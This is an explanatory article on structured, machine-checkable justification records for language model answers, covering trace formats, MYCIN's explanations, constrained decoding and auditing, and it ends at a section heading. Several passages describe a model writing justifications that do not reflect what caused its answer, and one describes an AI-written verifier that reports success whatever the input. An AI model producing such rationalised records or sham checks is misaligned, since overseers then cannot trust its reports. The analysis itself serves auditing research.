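# Machine-readable justifications for language model outputs: tracing, auditing and labelling training data

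## What a machine-readable justification is and why one would want it

A machine-readable justification, or justification record ("record" for short), is a structured list of the reasons for a language model's answer that a program can parse. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, and usually the same model writes both the answer and the justification. Each premise, rule and conclusion has its own entry in the record. A step consists of a conclusion, the rule behind it and pointers to the earlier entries it depends on.

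Models more often produce free-text reasoning, also called chain of thought, which is ordinary prose that comes before or after the answer. Anyone can read it, but it is hard to write a program that finds where one inference ends and the next begins, or which earlier sentence a "therefore" depends on. A machine-readable record marks both explicitly.

Records need not look like formal logic. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write each step as a line that resembles a Python function call, with inputs, outputs and a name from a small vocabulary. In a medical calculation, a step named analyze_input returns the list of rules to apply, get_data steps pull values out of the patient's notes, and a sum_rules step adds up the results. These lines are not run as code. Their layout is fixed, but their inputs and outputs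 can be any text.

### One refund decision in two forms

Suppose an airline refunds in full any ticket that the passenger cancels within 24 hours of purchase (R1), unless the flight departs less than 7 days after purchase (R2). A passenger buys a ticket on 10 March and cancels it 20 hours later. The flight departs on 15 March, five days after purchase, so R2 applies and the passenger does not get a full refund.

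In free text, a model might justify the decision like this:

> The passenger cancelled inside the 24-hour window, which would normally mean a full refund. But the flight leaves five days after the booking, and the policy excludes flights that leave so soon, so no full refund is due.

The same decision as a record:

```
F1  fact        purchase: 10 March                        source: booking
F2  fact        cancellation: 20 hours after purchase     source: cancellation log
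F3  fact        departure: 15 March                       source: booking
R1  rule        cancellation within 24 hours of purchase
                -> full refund                            source: policy, clause 1
R2  rule        departure less than 7 days after purchase
                -> no full refund, despite R1             source: policy, clause 2
C1  conclusion  departure is 5 days after purchase        from: F1, F3
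C2  conclusion  no full refund                            from: C1, R2
```

The record is longer and duller than the prose and adds little except identifiers for the facts, claims and policy clauses. With these, a program can subtract the dates behind C1, look up clause 2 of the policy, and work out that C2 would lose its support if F3 turned out to be wrong.

Now take a flawed record for the same ticket:

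```
F1  fact        purchase: 10 March                        source: booking
F2  fact        cancellation: 20 hours after purchase     source: cancellation log
R1  rule        cancellation within 24 hours of purchase
                -> full refund                            source: policy, clause 1
C1  conclusion  full refund                               from: F2, R1
```

The departure date and R2 are missing, and the passenger gets money that the airline does not owe, even though each entry above the conclusion matches its source.

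### Five properties that come apart

Asking whether a record like this is "good" combines at least five questions, and they have different answers for the flawed record.

| Property | Meaning | The flawed refund record |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | A program can parse the record, and every pointer leads to an existing entry | Yes |
| Valid | The conclusion of each step follows from its stated premises and rule | Yes |
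| Grounded | The cited source, input or policy supports each premise | Yes |
| Complete | The record leaves out no fact or rule that bears on the conclusion | No |
| Faithful | The record reflects what caused the model's answer | Unknown |

A valid justification can still reach the wrong conclusion if it leaves out a relevant fact or rule. In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more, but under a policy with exceptions, an added premise can overturn it. If F3 and R2 are restored to the flawed record, the refund no longer follows. A checker that goes through that record step by step will find nothing wrong, because the error is in what the record omits. To catch it, someone has to compare the record with the policy and the booking themselves.

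The line between grounded and complete is also less sharp than the table makes it look. In the invented policy, R2 is a separate clause, so the quotation of R1 is exact and the fault is omitting R2. If the airline had joined the two clauses into one sentence with "unless", a strict reviewer would treat the same omission as a misquotation and call the premise ungrounded.

An incomplete record does not always lead to a wrong answer, either. Leng and colleagues give the example of a medical calculation where their flawed trace differs from the ideal one in three places: it uses the wrong patient measurement to decide whether the first rule applies, it skips the second rule, and it doesn't explicitly check that a measurement is in the units the third rule requires. The final answer is still right, so the model would get full marks if it were graded only against an answer key.

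Faithfulness differs from the other properties because reading the record can't establish it. If the model simply overlooked R2, the flawed record is a faithful account of a bad decision. But if the passenger's message was furious and the model tends to grant refunds to furious customers, the record could be identical, citing R1 for a decision that had another cause. The correct record could be unfaithful too. A model that rejects nearly every refund claim would decide this ticket correctly and could still write out all seven entries.

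*Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, by Bowers and Ludäscher, proposes that trust in an AI system's claim should rest on the evidence for it, whether or not the justification is faithful to how the system reached the claim. The paper borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone came upon a claim) and the context of justification (what supports it), and relies only on the second. Its clearest example is from arithmetic. An AI system claims that N = 474,397,531 is prime and supplies a Pratt certificate, which consists of the prime factors of N − 1 (2, 3, 5 and 251) and another number *a*, called the witness. The checker confirms that *a* raised to the power N − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by N, and that *a* raised to (N − 1)/*p* does not, for each prime factor *p*. If both hold, N is prime. The check doesn't depend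 on what went on inside the model, and it takes far less work than finding the certificate.

This argument is persuasive for prime numbers but applies only partly to refunds. A Pratt certificate is always complete because no overlooked fact can make a prime composite, whereas an overlooked clause can invalidate a refund. A checked record also supports only one answer. Faithfulness matters a good deal to an airline that wants to know how the model will treat the next ten thousand tickets, including those nobody checks, because the airline needs to know what drives the model's answers.

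### The case for records

The most obvious advantage is that a program can count things. In Leng and colleagues' calculations, for example, if analyze_input returned five rules and the trace contains only four evaluation steps, the model skipped one. A program can check this without understanding medicine. The airline could run a similar query over a year of decisions to find every full refund whose record has no entry for the departure date. With free text, somebody would have to read the paragraphs or trust a second language model to read them.

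Counting across many cases also reveals faults that look harmless in a single case. A missing departure date in one record may be a slip, but if the date is missing for a third of the refunds from one sales channel, that suggests the channel's booking data never reached the model.

Separate entries also make disagreement easier. A passenger who thinks the cancellation log is off by an hour can dispute F2, and everyone can see which conclusions depend on it. The idea is more than fifty years old. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of explanation in the medical program MYCIN, credits a 1973 essay by Gorry with a requirement that shaped the project, namely that a program must identify the steps and facts in a deduction so that an expert can correct them one at a time.

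Finally, other software can do some of the checking. A calendar function can verify C1 in the refund record, and a text search can confirm that clause 2 exists. Once somebody has translated the rules into logic, a solver can test whether the conclusion follows.

### MYCIN, where the explanation was the program

The obvious precedent for machine-readable justifications is the rule-based expert system, a program whose knowledge consists of if-then rules that specialists supply. The best documented is MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and which antibiotics to use. A typical rule is that if the gram stain of the organism is negative and its shape is coccus, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The number is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

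MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could draw conclusions about the organism's identity and tried them one by one. If a rule's premise had not been established, MYCIN made establishing it a new goal and tried the rules for that goal. It prompted the physician for any facts it needed from outside the program.

The form of the rules made explanation possible. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes each rule as executable LISP code, which the program ran to reach its conclusions. The rules used a small fixed set of building blocks, so other parts of the program could also inspect the same code and translate it into English.

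Explanation began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe added a RULE command that printed, in LISP, the rule that had prompted the current question, and the group realised that an English version would be useful to physicians. Davis replaced the command with WHY, added HOW, and had the program keep a history tree. Each node represented a goal and recorded how the program had pursued it, including which rules had failed and on which clause.

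*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the physician types WHY. The program prints Rule 037, separating the three premises already established (the gram stain, the shape of the organism, and how it grows with and without oxygen) from the fourth, which it has just asked about. Typing WHY again brings up the larger goal, identifying the organism. The physician then uses HOW to move back down, picking the premise about oxygen, which brings up Rule 027, and then the gram stain, which came from the physician's own answer to question 11. The physician has now followed a chain of steps down to its source, much as one might with the refund record.

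One large difference from a language model's record is that the part of MYCIN that applied the rules wrote the log while applying them. WHY and HOW played back this log, so their explanations were faithful by construction. *Explanation* (1980) is a chapter on TEIRESIAS, the program in which Davis developed these facilities. It puts accuracy first among its design criteria, above ease of understanding, and acknowledges a constant temptation to "dress things up" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive. Even this guarantee of faithfulness had limits. Some rule writers had arranged clauses to control the order in which the program pursued its goals, and nothing in the system marked these rules.

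A faithful trace could show which rule MYCIN had used without explaining the reason for the rule. William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and tried to turn MYCIN's rules into a course for medical students. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, points out that the rule omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not represent this information, so a student who typed WHY got the rule and no further explanation. The program also could not explain the order in which it investigated a case. For example, it established that a patient had meningitis before establishing that the infection was bacterial because the rule's author had put the clauses in that order, without recording a reason.

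Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, make the same complaint about a rule that pairs the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second drug. The rule does not mention that the two work better together in serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Wallis and Shortliffe judged that MYCIN's responses accurately described part of its reasoning, but that its rules often left out the causes a novice would need.

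How much a record should include depends on the reader's purpose. Clancey notes that a causal explanation can always go one level deeper, and his own expansion of the tetracycline rule soon reaches chemical bonding. A refund clerk can stop at clause 2 without knowing why the airline chose seven days. A physician deciding whether a child's infection is serious enough to override the tetracycline rule needs to know that the harm is to bones and teeth. A decade later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) called such explanations post-hoc design rationales. They help later readers understand why somebody wrote a rule and improve it, but they do not prove it correct.

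### What changes when a language model writes the record

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, appends it to the text and starts again. It computes these probabilities using a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted. None of the parameters is labelled as a rule, so the model has no rule base to print as a justification.

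Two later stages of training matter for records. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples of the output they want and adjust its parameters to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more probable.

Leng and colleagues use both. They first train the openly available Qwen2.5-7B on traces written by larger models, to teach it the record format. They then use reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for correct format. Neither reward depends on whether the intermediate steps are right. In discussing their medical example, they note that this kind of training will reinforce a flawed trace that happens to end in the right answer.

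When a model writes "from: F2, R1", it is only producing more tokens, and a line that begins with evaluate_rule does not run a rule evaluator. The record can influence the answer only if the model writes it first, because the model then computes the answer from text that includes the record. That text also includes the original question, however, and the model may get its answer from there. In experiments where researchers edited the record, the answer did not always change to match. MYCIN's guarantee applies only if a separate program computes the answer from the record, and even then it covers only the step from record to answer. It does not explain why the model chose those premises and left out others.

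### The case against

The most serious objection is that readers may trust a neat record more than they should. Bowers and Ludäscher's second example shows how easily this can happen. They had an AI system read 164 pages of briefs in a United States Supreme Court case and turn them into a graph of 40 arguments, with 52 attacks and 40 relations of support between them. They then asked it to write a program to verify the graph. The program reports success on two checks. The first does test that both ends of each of the 92 links are arguments in the graph. The second is meant to test "temporal consistency", meaning that the links respect the order in which the parties filed their briefs. But the loop for this check, as printed, looks up which two briefs each attack connects and never compares them, so the program shows a tick whatever the graph contains. Its table of filing dates is also wrong,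 because it puts the supporting organisations' brief before the respondent's, although the respondent's was filed a week earlier. The system did add that legal accuracy needs an expert, but a busy reader will remember the ticks rather than that caveat.

People want explanations so much that false ones are a worry. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports a survey of 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The same chapter lists five reasons to want explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. A false explanation serves the last two as well as a true one. Clancey describes medical students who learned to read low glucose in the spinal fluid as a sign of bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that picture, but it is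 still a good way to remember the sign. MYCIN at least persuaded people with a log of what it had done, while a language model's record can be just as clear with no such log behind it. This evidence does not measure how much readers over-trust a tidy record, which would require experiments on readers.

Records also take effort. Somebody has to choose the vocabulary, write the examples and maintain the checks, and much of that work has to be redone for each new task. Leng and colleagues wrote their checks by hand, separately for two kinds of medical calculation. *Explanation* had already concluded that designers could not add an explanation facility to a finished system and had to plan for it early.

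A record is also limited to what its format can express. Davis and colleagues did not find MYCIN's format restrictive, and all but a handful of its roughly 200 rules fitted. The exceptions, rules of the form "for each organism such that…", needed a different technique. Clancey, who wanted to teach from the same rules, was less satisfied because the language could not express that a white cell count is one component of a complete blood count. Every explanation therefore lacked a relation that any physician takes for granted.

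Leng and colleagues compared two versions of their model, one trained to write records, which are a narrow format, and the other to write free text. Averaged over all ten benchmarks, the two scored about the same, at 59.9% for records and 59.1% for free text. The record version did better on medical calculations, scoring 43.2% against 38.4% on those that apply a set of rules and 83.6% against 75.9% on those that apply a formula. Some of that gain may come from differences in the training examples, because larger models wrote all of the records, while part of the free text came from solutions supplied with the datasets. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the record version did worse, with 34.3% against 38.4%.

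## Choosing a format and getting a model to write in it

A stricter format lets a program check more of a record but is harder for a model to write in. Formats range from prose with a few labels to complete proofs in a formal language. To get records in a chosen format, developers can show a model examples, train it, block the tokens that would break the format, or have a second model turn finished prose into a record.

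### Four degrees of structure

In labelled prose, the loosest format, the model writes ordinary sentences under fixed headings:

```
FACTS     The passenger bought the ticket on 10 March and cancelled it
          20 hours later. The flight departs on 15 March.
RULES     Clause 2 rules out a full refund if the flight departs less
          than 7 days after purchase.
DECISION  No full refund.
```

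A program can check that all the parts are present and extract the decision, but it can't determine which facts the decision depends on or how many rules a paragraph under RULES contains.

A function-call trace gives each step a name, a list of inputs and an output. In *Watch Your Steps*, Cohen and Cohen (2024) developed Program Trace Prompting, a way of getting models to write such traces. One of their tasks is to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For a sentence in which Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown, the trace calls sport_for on the player's name, which returns "soccer", and again on the phrase about the touchdown, which returns "NFL football and rugby". It then passes both results to consistent_sports, which returns False. As with the medical traces described earlier, no code runs. The language model writes both the calls and the values they "return", because a short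 Python program could hardly list the sport of every athlete.

Step C2 of the refund record, which applies clause 2 to the departure date, looks like this as a function call:

```
Calling evaluate_rule('departure less than 7 days after purchase
                       -> no full refund, despite R1',
                      'departure is 5 days after purchase')...
...evaluate_rule returned 'no full refund'
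```

A program can now count the evaluate_rule steps and list their inputs. But the pointers to C1 and R2 are gone, so the program has to recover them by searching for earlier steps that returned the same text. That search can catch an error that is easy to miss by eye. In a faulty trace that Cohen and Cohen reproduce, sport_for returns "soccer" for Cazorla, but consistent_sports then receives "rugby" and returns True. Each output is reasonable for its inputs, but the value was copied incorrectly between steps.

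Leng and colleagues use the same notation, but before the trace their model writes a "partial program" that lists the functions it is about to use, with their input and output types and a short description of each, but no code. One training example asks how many seats are free in a 500-seat auditorium when two-fifths are taken and a tenth are broken. The partial program declares analyze_input, convert_to_equations and simplify_equation, and the trace then calls simplify_equation repeatedly until it returns 250. The model can therefore define its own vocabulary of functions for a new type of problem. An airline would probably prefer to fix the vocabulary itself, so that the same query works on every record.

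The next degree of structure restores the pointers and writes conclusions as logical formulas. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, use JSON or YAML, two common text formats for data with named fields. In their format, called PRoSFI, each step has four fields:

- `id`, a label that later steps can refer to
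- `dependencies`, the premises and earlier steps on which this step relies
- `conclusion`, one new formula
- `rule`, the rule of inference that leads to the conclusion

Each step must have fewer than five dependencies, which keeps it small enough to check separately. The last step must match one of the answer options.

Suppose somebody has already translated R2 as `departs_within_7_days ticket → ¬full_refund ticket`, where the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not", and C1 as `departs_within_7_days ticket`. Step C2 becomes:

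```json
{
  "id": "C2",
  "dependencies": ["C1", "R2"],
  "conclusion": "¬full_refund ticket",
  "rule": "Modus Ponens"
}
```

The `rule` field now names a general pattern of inference, such as modus ponens ("if A then B; A; therefore B"). The airline's rule R2 is now one of the dependencies.

Models fill in this field loosely. Chen and colleagues ask for a single inference rule per step in their prompt, but the first step of their worked example has two, "Universal Instantiation + Modus Ponens". Their published scoring procedure checks the format, the final answer and whether the formulas follow, but doesn't separately check the rule's name. Their problems also give a formula for each premise, so the model doesn't have to translate the premises itself, whereas someone would first have to write the formulas for an airline's policy.

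The strictest format is a full proof in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every inference in it is correct. After declaring the ticket and the two predicates, one could write C2 in Lean as:

```lean
example (C1 : departs_within_7_days ticket)
        (R2 : departs_within_7_days ticket → ¬ full_refund ticket) :
        ¬ full_refund ticket := R2 C1
```

The last part, `R2 C1`, is the proof, which applies R2 to C1. In the JSON format, the model states only which claims follow from which, and a separate prover looks for the proof. In Lean, the model also has to write the proof, which is trivial for this step but not for a long chain of reasoning.

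Chen and colleagues tried to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write Lean directly after its prose reasoning. They tested it on artificial logic problems and counted an attempt as a full success if the final answer was correct and every step passed the checker. The model fully succeeded in 13.77% of its attempts at the hard problems and 4.35% at an extra-hard set. When its Lean code did compile, the proof was often a single call to `simp`, a command that makes Lean search for a simplification automatically, so it revealed almost nothing about the reasoning in the prose.

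In Chen and colleagues' table, the Lean model did worse than a model rewarded only for format and final answers on just the extra-hard set, where its accuracy was 83.15% against 86.96%. On the hard set it was slightly more accurate, at 92.29% against 91.31%, and a language model acting as judge rated more of its reasoning sound. The paper's text nevertheless says that accuracy and soundness both fell. The Lean model answered most hard problems correctly but usually failed to produce a proof that a program could check.

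This result is about small models, not Lean in general. Chen and colleagues cite Delta-Prover, which solved 95.9% of a standard set of formal mathematics problems by having a general-purpose language model break problems into parts and revise failed attempts. Developers who can afford to run such a system have less reason to avoid full proofs, at least for material that somebody has already formalised.

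| Format | What a program can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled prose | Whether the required parts are present | Which facts support the decision |
| Function-call trace | Names, number and order of steps; whether inputs match earlier outputs | Whether most free-text outputs follow from their inputs |
| JSON steps with formulas | Whether each conclusion follows from the entries it cites | Whether the formulas match the policy |
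| Lean proof | Every inference in the proof | Whether the formulas match the policy |

For a policy in ordinary English, moving from JSON steps to Lean removes little of the remaining risk, because a mistranslated clause will pass the checks in both formats. Moving from labelled prose to either of the middle formats helps much more.

### Rules with exceptions

Adding R1 to the formulas above produces a contradiction. R1 becomes "if the passenger cancels within 24 hours, full refund" and R2 becomes "if the flight departs within 7 days, no full refund". This ticket meets both conditions, so the premises imply both a full refund and no full refund. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a solver would accept either decision. The original record avoided this with the words "despite R1", which the translation dropped.

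One remedy is to write the exception into the rule:

```
cancelled_within_24h ∧ ¬departs_within_7_days → full_refund
```

Here ∧ means "and". To use this version of R1, a record must establish that the flight does not depart within 7 days. The flawed refund record, which left out the departure date, would fail at that step, so checking each step would now catch the omission, which it could not do before. But every new exception changes the rule, and every record must then rule out every exception, including those for strikes and volcanic ash.

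Many policies and statutes instead state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in others. Logicians represent these with defeasible rules, which normally hold but can be overridden. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates guidelines such as tax law and contract clauses into three parts: a default rule, an exception rule with the opposite conclusion, and a statement that the exception overrides the default. A language model first selects the relevant guidelines and turns them into a graph of concepts and rules. It then writes a program for ErgoAI, a logic system that supports overriding. A script repairs small syntax errors, and any fact or rule that still doesn't compile is discarded.

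Discarding rules that fail to compile is dangerous when rules have exceptions. If R2 fails to compile but R1 compiles, the remaining program grants the refund. Nananukul and colleagues recognise that discarding may lose useful information, so they give a language model the whole remaining program and the earlier graph as well as the results that ErgoAI computed. The language model makes the final decision, so it could still apply a lost exception, but the logic program does not determine the answer. On their tests, the method improved on the strongest alternative by up to 13.2% for conditional statements and 10.2% for negation, but only by up to 5.5% for statements with exceptions.

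An argument graph goes further and records the arguments that lost. Bowers, Caminada and colleagues (2026), in *ABDA-NL*, describe a tool that stores facts, assumptions and rules in a YAML file and computes which conclusions stand. It has strict rules, which allow no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which it writes with a double arrow. Each defeasible rule has a name. A minus sign means "not", so the refund policy would read:

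```
cancelled_within_24h   =>  full_refund    [r1]
departs_within_7_days  =>  -full_refund   [r2]
```

The two rules lead to opposite conclusions, so each argument attacks the other. Bowers and colleagues call this a rebuttal. If both rules have the same strength, neither argument defeats the other and the tool labels both conclusions "undecided". The airline has to give r2 a higher strength so that the argument from r1 fails and "no full refund" becomes an accepted conclusion.

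An exception can also attack the rule itself. One of the tool's examples is the legal dispute *Popov v. Hayashi*, about who owned a baseball. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then normally he had it. Under another, the first rule does not apply because his testimony was inconsistent. This attack, called an undercut, removes one reason for thinking that Popov had control but doesn't show that he lacked it. Writing clause 2 as an undercut of r1 would therefore remove the passenger's claim to a refund under r1 without establishing that no refund is due. The difference matters if the passenger has another ground for a refund.

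Each assumption and defeasible rule in the file has a switch. If a user turns r2 off, the tool recomputes the graph and lists the conclusions that change. The passenger can see that the airline considered r1 and which rule defeated it. As with MYCIN, a separate program works out the conclusions, so the graph accurately explains its labels. The graph can't account for rules that nobody entered, so without r2 the tool will accept the full refund.

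### Teaching a model the format

The simplest method is a few-shot prompt, which puts a few worked examples before the new question. Cohen and Cohen start with three prose examples for each task. The prompt writer then writes a small Python program that reproduces only the reasoning in those examples, so a function such as sport_for can be a small lookup table. Running the program prints a trace of each example. The prompt writer puts the traces in the prompt, along with each function's name, input and output types, and description, but leaves out the code. They then ask the model to predict what the program would print for a new question.

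This takes some judgement, because the author's choices determine what a program can later check. For example, `sport_for` could return one sport or a list, and the author could drop the `consistent_sports` step because the original prose only implies it.

Cohen and Cohen tried the method on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult questions that includes arithmetic, logical deduction and spotting sarcasm. With the Claude Sonnet model for which they had developed the prompts, answers averaged 86.4% correct with traces and 85.5% with free text. Traces did significantly worse on two tasks, naming shapes from drawing code (40.0% against 53.3%) and logical deduction (87.9% against 96.3%), and significantly better on three. The largest gain was in multi-step arithmetic, from 73.7% to 87.9%. These results show that this model could write in the format with little or no loss of accuracy.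 The difference in the averages is too small to show that traces help, especially as Cohen and Cohen had refined the trace prompts on sample questions from each task.

The model also kept to the format. On a separate set of questions from the same tasks, 99.3% of the calls were well formed: each had a matching return, and the calls nested properly. The model never invented a function name. Most of the remaining errors came from quotation marks inside strings, which break Python's syntax unless the writer escapes them. A developer who expects passengers' messages to appear in the record should test for this.

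Weaker models did less well. Cohen and Cohen compared traces with free text on six of the tasks for a dozen other models. Most strong models scored within three or four points of their free-text results. All five openly available models did worse with traces, by 2.8 to 13.3 points, and one proprietary model fell from 92.6% to 68.0%. A few-shot prompt has to teach the format and the task together, and some of these models evidently couldn't handle both.

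A model trained to write in a format doesn't need the format explained in every prompt. Leng and colleagues used Program Trace Prompting to get traces from two larger Claude models for BIG-Bench Hard, school and competition mathematics, and medical calculations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these traces and then applied reinforcement learning, scoring several responses to each problem against one another. When the responses to a problem are all right or all wrong, the model learns little about correctness from the comparison, so they dropped half of the mathematics problems that the model always or never solved. The format reward came from a regular expression, a text pattern that a response either matches or doesn't, so it could confirm that a trace was present but not whether its steps were useful or padding.

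After fine-tuning alone, the model that wrote records averaged 48.4% over the ten benchmarks, and an otherwise similar model that wrote free text averaged 48.9%. Reinforcement learning raised both averages by more than ten points and left them almost equal. The record model did better on the medical calculations and worse on GPQA, and each model did better on five of the ten benchmarks.

Leng and colleagues also report that their model beats the best baseline by "nearly ten points" on the kinds of task it was trained on. That baseline is the standard instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 64.4% on those tasks against 73.2% for the record model. The free-text model given the same two stages of training averaged 70.5%, so only the remaining 2.7 points could be due to the format, and differences in the training examples may account for part of that. The medical tasks suit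 a record because they consist of extracting values and applying listed rules in order. A refund decision is much more like these tasks than like a hard physics question.

### Forcing the format

Examples and training make the right format likely, but constrained decoding enforces it. Before the model selects each token, a program checks the candidates against a grammar and blocks any that would break it. If the format requires an opening brace at that point, the model can produce nothing else. The output will parse unless the model reaches its length limit before closing the last brace.

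A grammar of this sort does little to constrain content. A schema can ensure that `dependencies` contains a list of labels, but it will accept "C7" even if the record stops at C6. Bowers and colleagues use a language model to translate plain-English requests into new rules for their argument graph, requiring it to answer in a fixed schema. Their software still has to check that each identifier exists, that new identifiers don't clash with old ones, and that the proposed combination makes sense. If a proposal fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to three attempts in all. The user then has to approve the result.

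Since *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), researchers have disputed whether such restrictions damage a model's reasoning. The paper compares a JSON mode that forces the model to answer in JSON, prompt instructions to follow a format, and prose answers that the model then converts to the format. It concludes that strict formats may hurt performance on reasoning tasks but can help with classification. With JSON mode, for instance, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis questions, possibly because the format narrowed the choice of answers. Converting prose answers afterwards gave nearly the same accuracy as unrestricted prose, except with the small LLaMA 3 8B, which sometimes made mistakes in the conversion.

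Moving from prose to forced JSON changes the prompt, the layout and the choice of tokens all at once. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) isolates the effect of restricting tokens. It argues on theoretical grounds that if the prompt already asks for the format the grammar enforces, blocking tokens removes only invalid outputs, so accuracy should not suffer. In its experiments, constrained output consistently beat unconstrained output when the prompt and format were the same. The paper agrees with the 2024 study that reasoning inside JSON can do worse than reasoning in free text, but it attributes the harm to the awkward layout, not to blocking tokens.

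*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It measures the effect of asking for JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across three models, the change in accuracy from asking ranged from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4. Enforcing the grammar then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, with the task and schema held fixed.

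The argument that the grammar removes only invalid outputs doesn't easily explain a loss of 25 points. The loss may occur because the grammar blocks tokens one at a time. Suppose a model is about to write "The flight leaves five days after purchase", but the grammar allows only a brace followed by a field called "decision". The model must then give a decision before it has compared the dates. The finished record is valid, but a valid record that began with the dates might have reached a better answer. *The Format Tax* (2026) makes the general point that blocking tokens pushes a model away from what it would otherwise have written. It also finds that, for most combinations of openly available model, task and format, asking for structured output lowered accuracy whether or not a grammar enforced the format.

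Using a larger model does not remove the problem either. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models suffer most because they need to write down intermediate results, and a rigid schema makes them fit these into field names and quoted strings designed for other software. When this fails, the model gives a wrong answer that follows the schema, so it passes a format check. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. With JSON, GPT-4o's score fell by 12.2 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 28.0 and Anthropic's Haiku's by 36.2, and XML had similar effects.

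But *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found almost the reverse when it used constrained decoding. One weak model that had failed every case in plain JSON rose to 75%, while the very large Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0% on its first attempt. The test cases were users, orders, companies and invoices, so the drop probably didn't come from a lack of room to work through a hard problem. A weak model may gain from constraints because it produces so much invalid output without them, but the Hermes result shows that a particular grammar can still lower a strong model's score.

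The clearest evidence concerns how much room a format leaves for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* tested GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems. The model got 60% right with free text, and slightly fewer with a loose JSON mode that required valid JSON but no particular fields, though that drop was not statistically significant. When the interface forced the model to answer through a function call, it wrote the arguments without reasoning first, and accuracy fell to 10%. *The Format Tax* found that letting a model reason freely first, either in extended thinking or in a draft that it then reformatted, recovered most of the accuracy lost to formatting. Recent closed models lost almost none to begin with.

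So the 2024 warning still applies to many small and openly available models, and to any interface that leaves no room for reasoning, but it is a poor guide to the best current systems. Most of these experiments also asked for an answer in a structured format, whereas a justification record has steps where the model can reason. The trace experiments are therefore closer to the case of the refund record, and in them the better models lost little on average. Anyone planning to use records should run the same questions through their own model in free text, with the format requested, and with the format enforced. They should also test field order, since putting the decision last is an easy way to leave room for the reasoning.

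### Writing the record afterwards

Letting a model reason freely before it writes the record protects accuracy but weakens the connection between the record and the reasoning. Chen and colleagues have their model reason in prose and then summarise its inferences as JSON steps, which they acknowledge may not cover everything in the prose. For example, the prose might assume that all budget fares are non-refundable while the summary cites only clause 2. Each step in the summary would pass a check, and anyone reading only the summary would miss the assumption.

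Still more is lost if the model answers before it writes any reasons. The record then can't have influenced the answer, and the model can fit the record to whatever answer it gave. It can use R1 and the cancellation time to justify a mistaken refund as neatly as it would justify a correct refusal. Writing down the departure date also comes too late to help the model see that clause 2 applies. And researchers can no longer test the record by editing it and checking whether the answer changes.

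Putting the record before the answer avoids these problems, but the model may already have reached an answer in earlier prose. A step can also depend on text that is not listed among its inputs.

A second model can also write the record, working from the first model's finished prose. The first model then doesn't have to reason in a set format, and the method also works on old transcripts. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) does this for models solving grid puzzles. A set of text patterns and a language model, GPT-5.2, extract individual claims from the prose, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9". Another pass removes claims that the text doesn't support. For each remaining claim, the smaller GPT-5-mini reads the transcript up to that point and either identifies one rule and the earlier claims that led to it, or marks the claim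 as simply stated. If a premise is missing from the text, the software inserts a placeholder. The puzzle program can then check most of the claims against the known solution.

The claims are easier to extract than the links between them. Across three extractions from the same transcript, the average overlap between the sets of claims (the number two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either) ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, depending on which model had written the transcript. Of 200 extracted rule applications checked by hand, 151 (75.5%) were fully correct, and most of the faulty ones lacked a premise.

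That accuracy is good enough for comparing models over many transcripts. Berdoz and colleagues' overall measure of how focused the reasoning was varied by only 1.9% when they used other models for the extraction. The accuracy is much less satisfactory for a single decision. If errors were independent, a chain of five links would be entirely correct only about a quarter of the time. The typical error, an omission, is also the worst one for this purpose. If an extracted refund record lacks a departure date, the first model may never have considered the date or the second may have failed to copy it, and someone would have to go back to the prose to find out.

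Extraction also requires access to the model's full reasoning. Companies with closed models usually do not release it, so Berdoz and colleagues could extract records only from openly available models. They also had to define the types of claim and rule separately for each puzzle, so extraction still requires choosing a vocabulary.

A late record can still support a decision, whichever model wrote it, because the airline can check its entries and have a separate program calculate the refund from them. If the program's result differs from the model's answer, the case can go to a clerk. If the airline then pays according to the program's result, the payment depends on the record even though the model's original answer did not.

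## Checking that each conclusion follows

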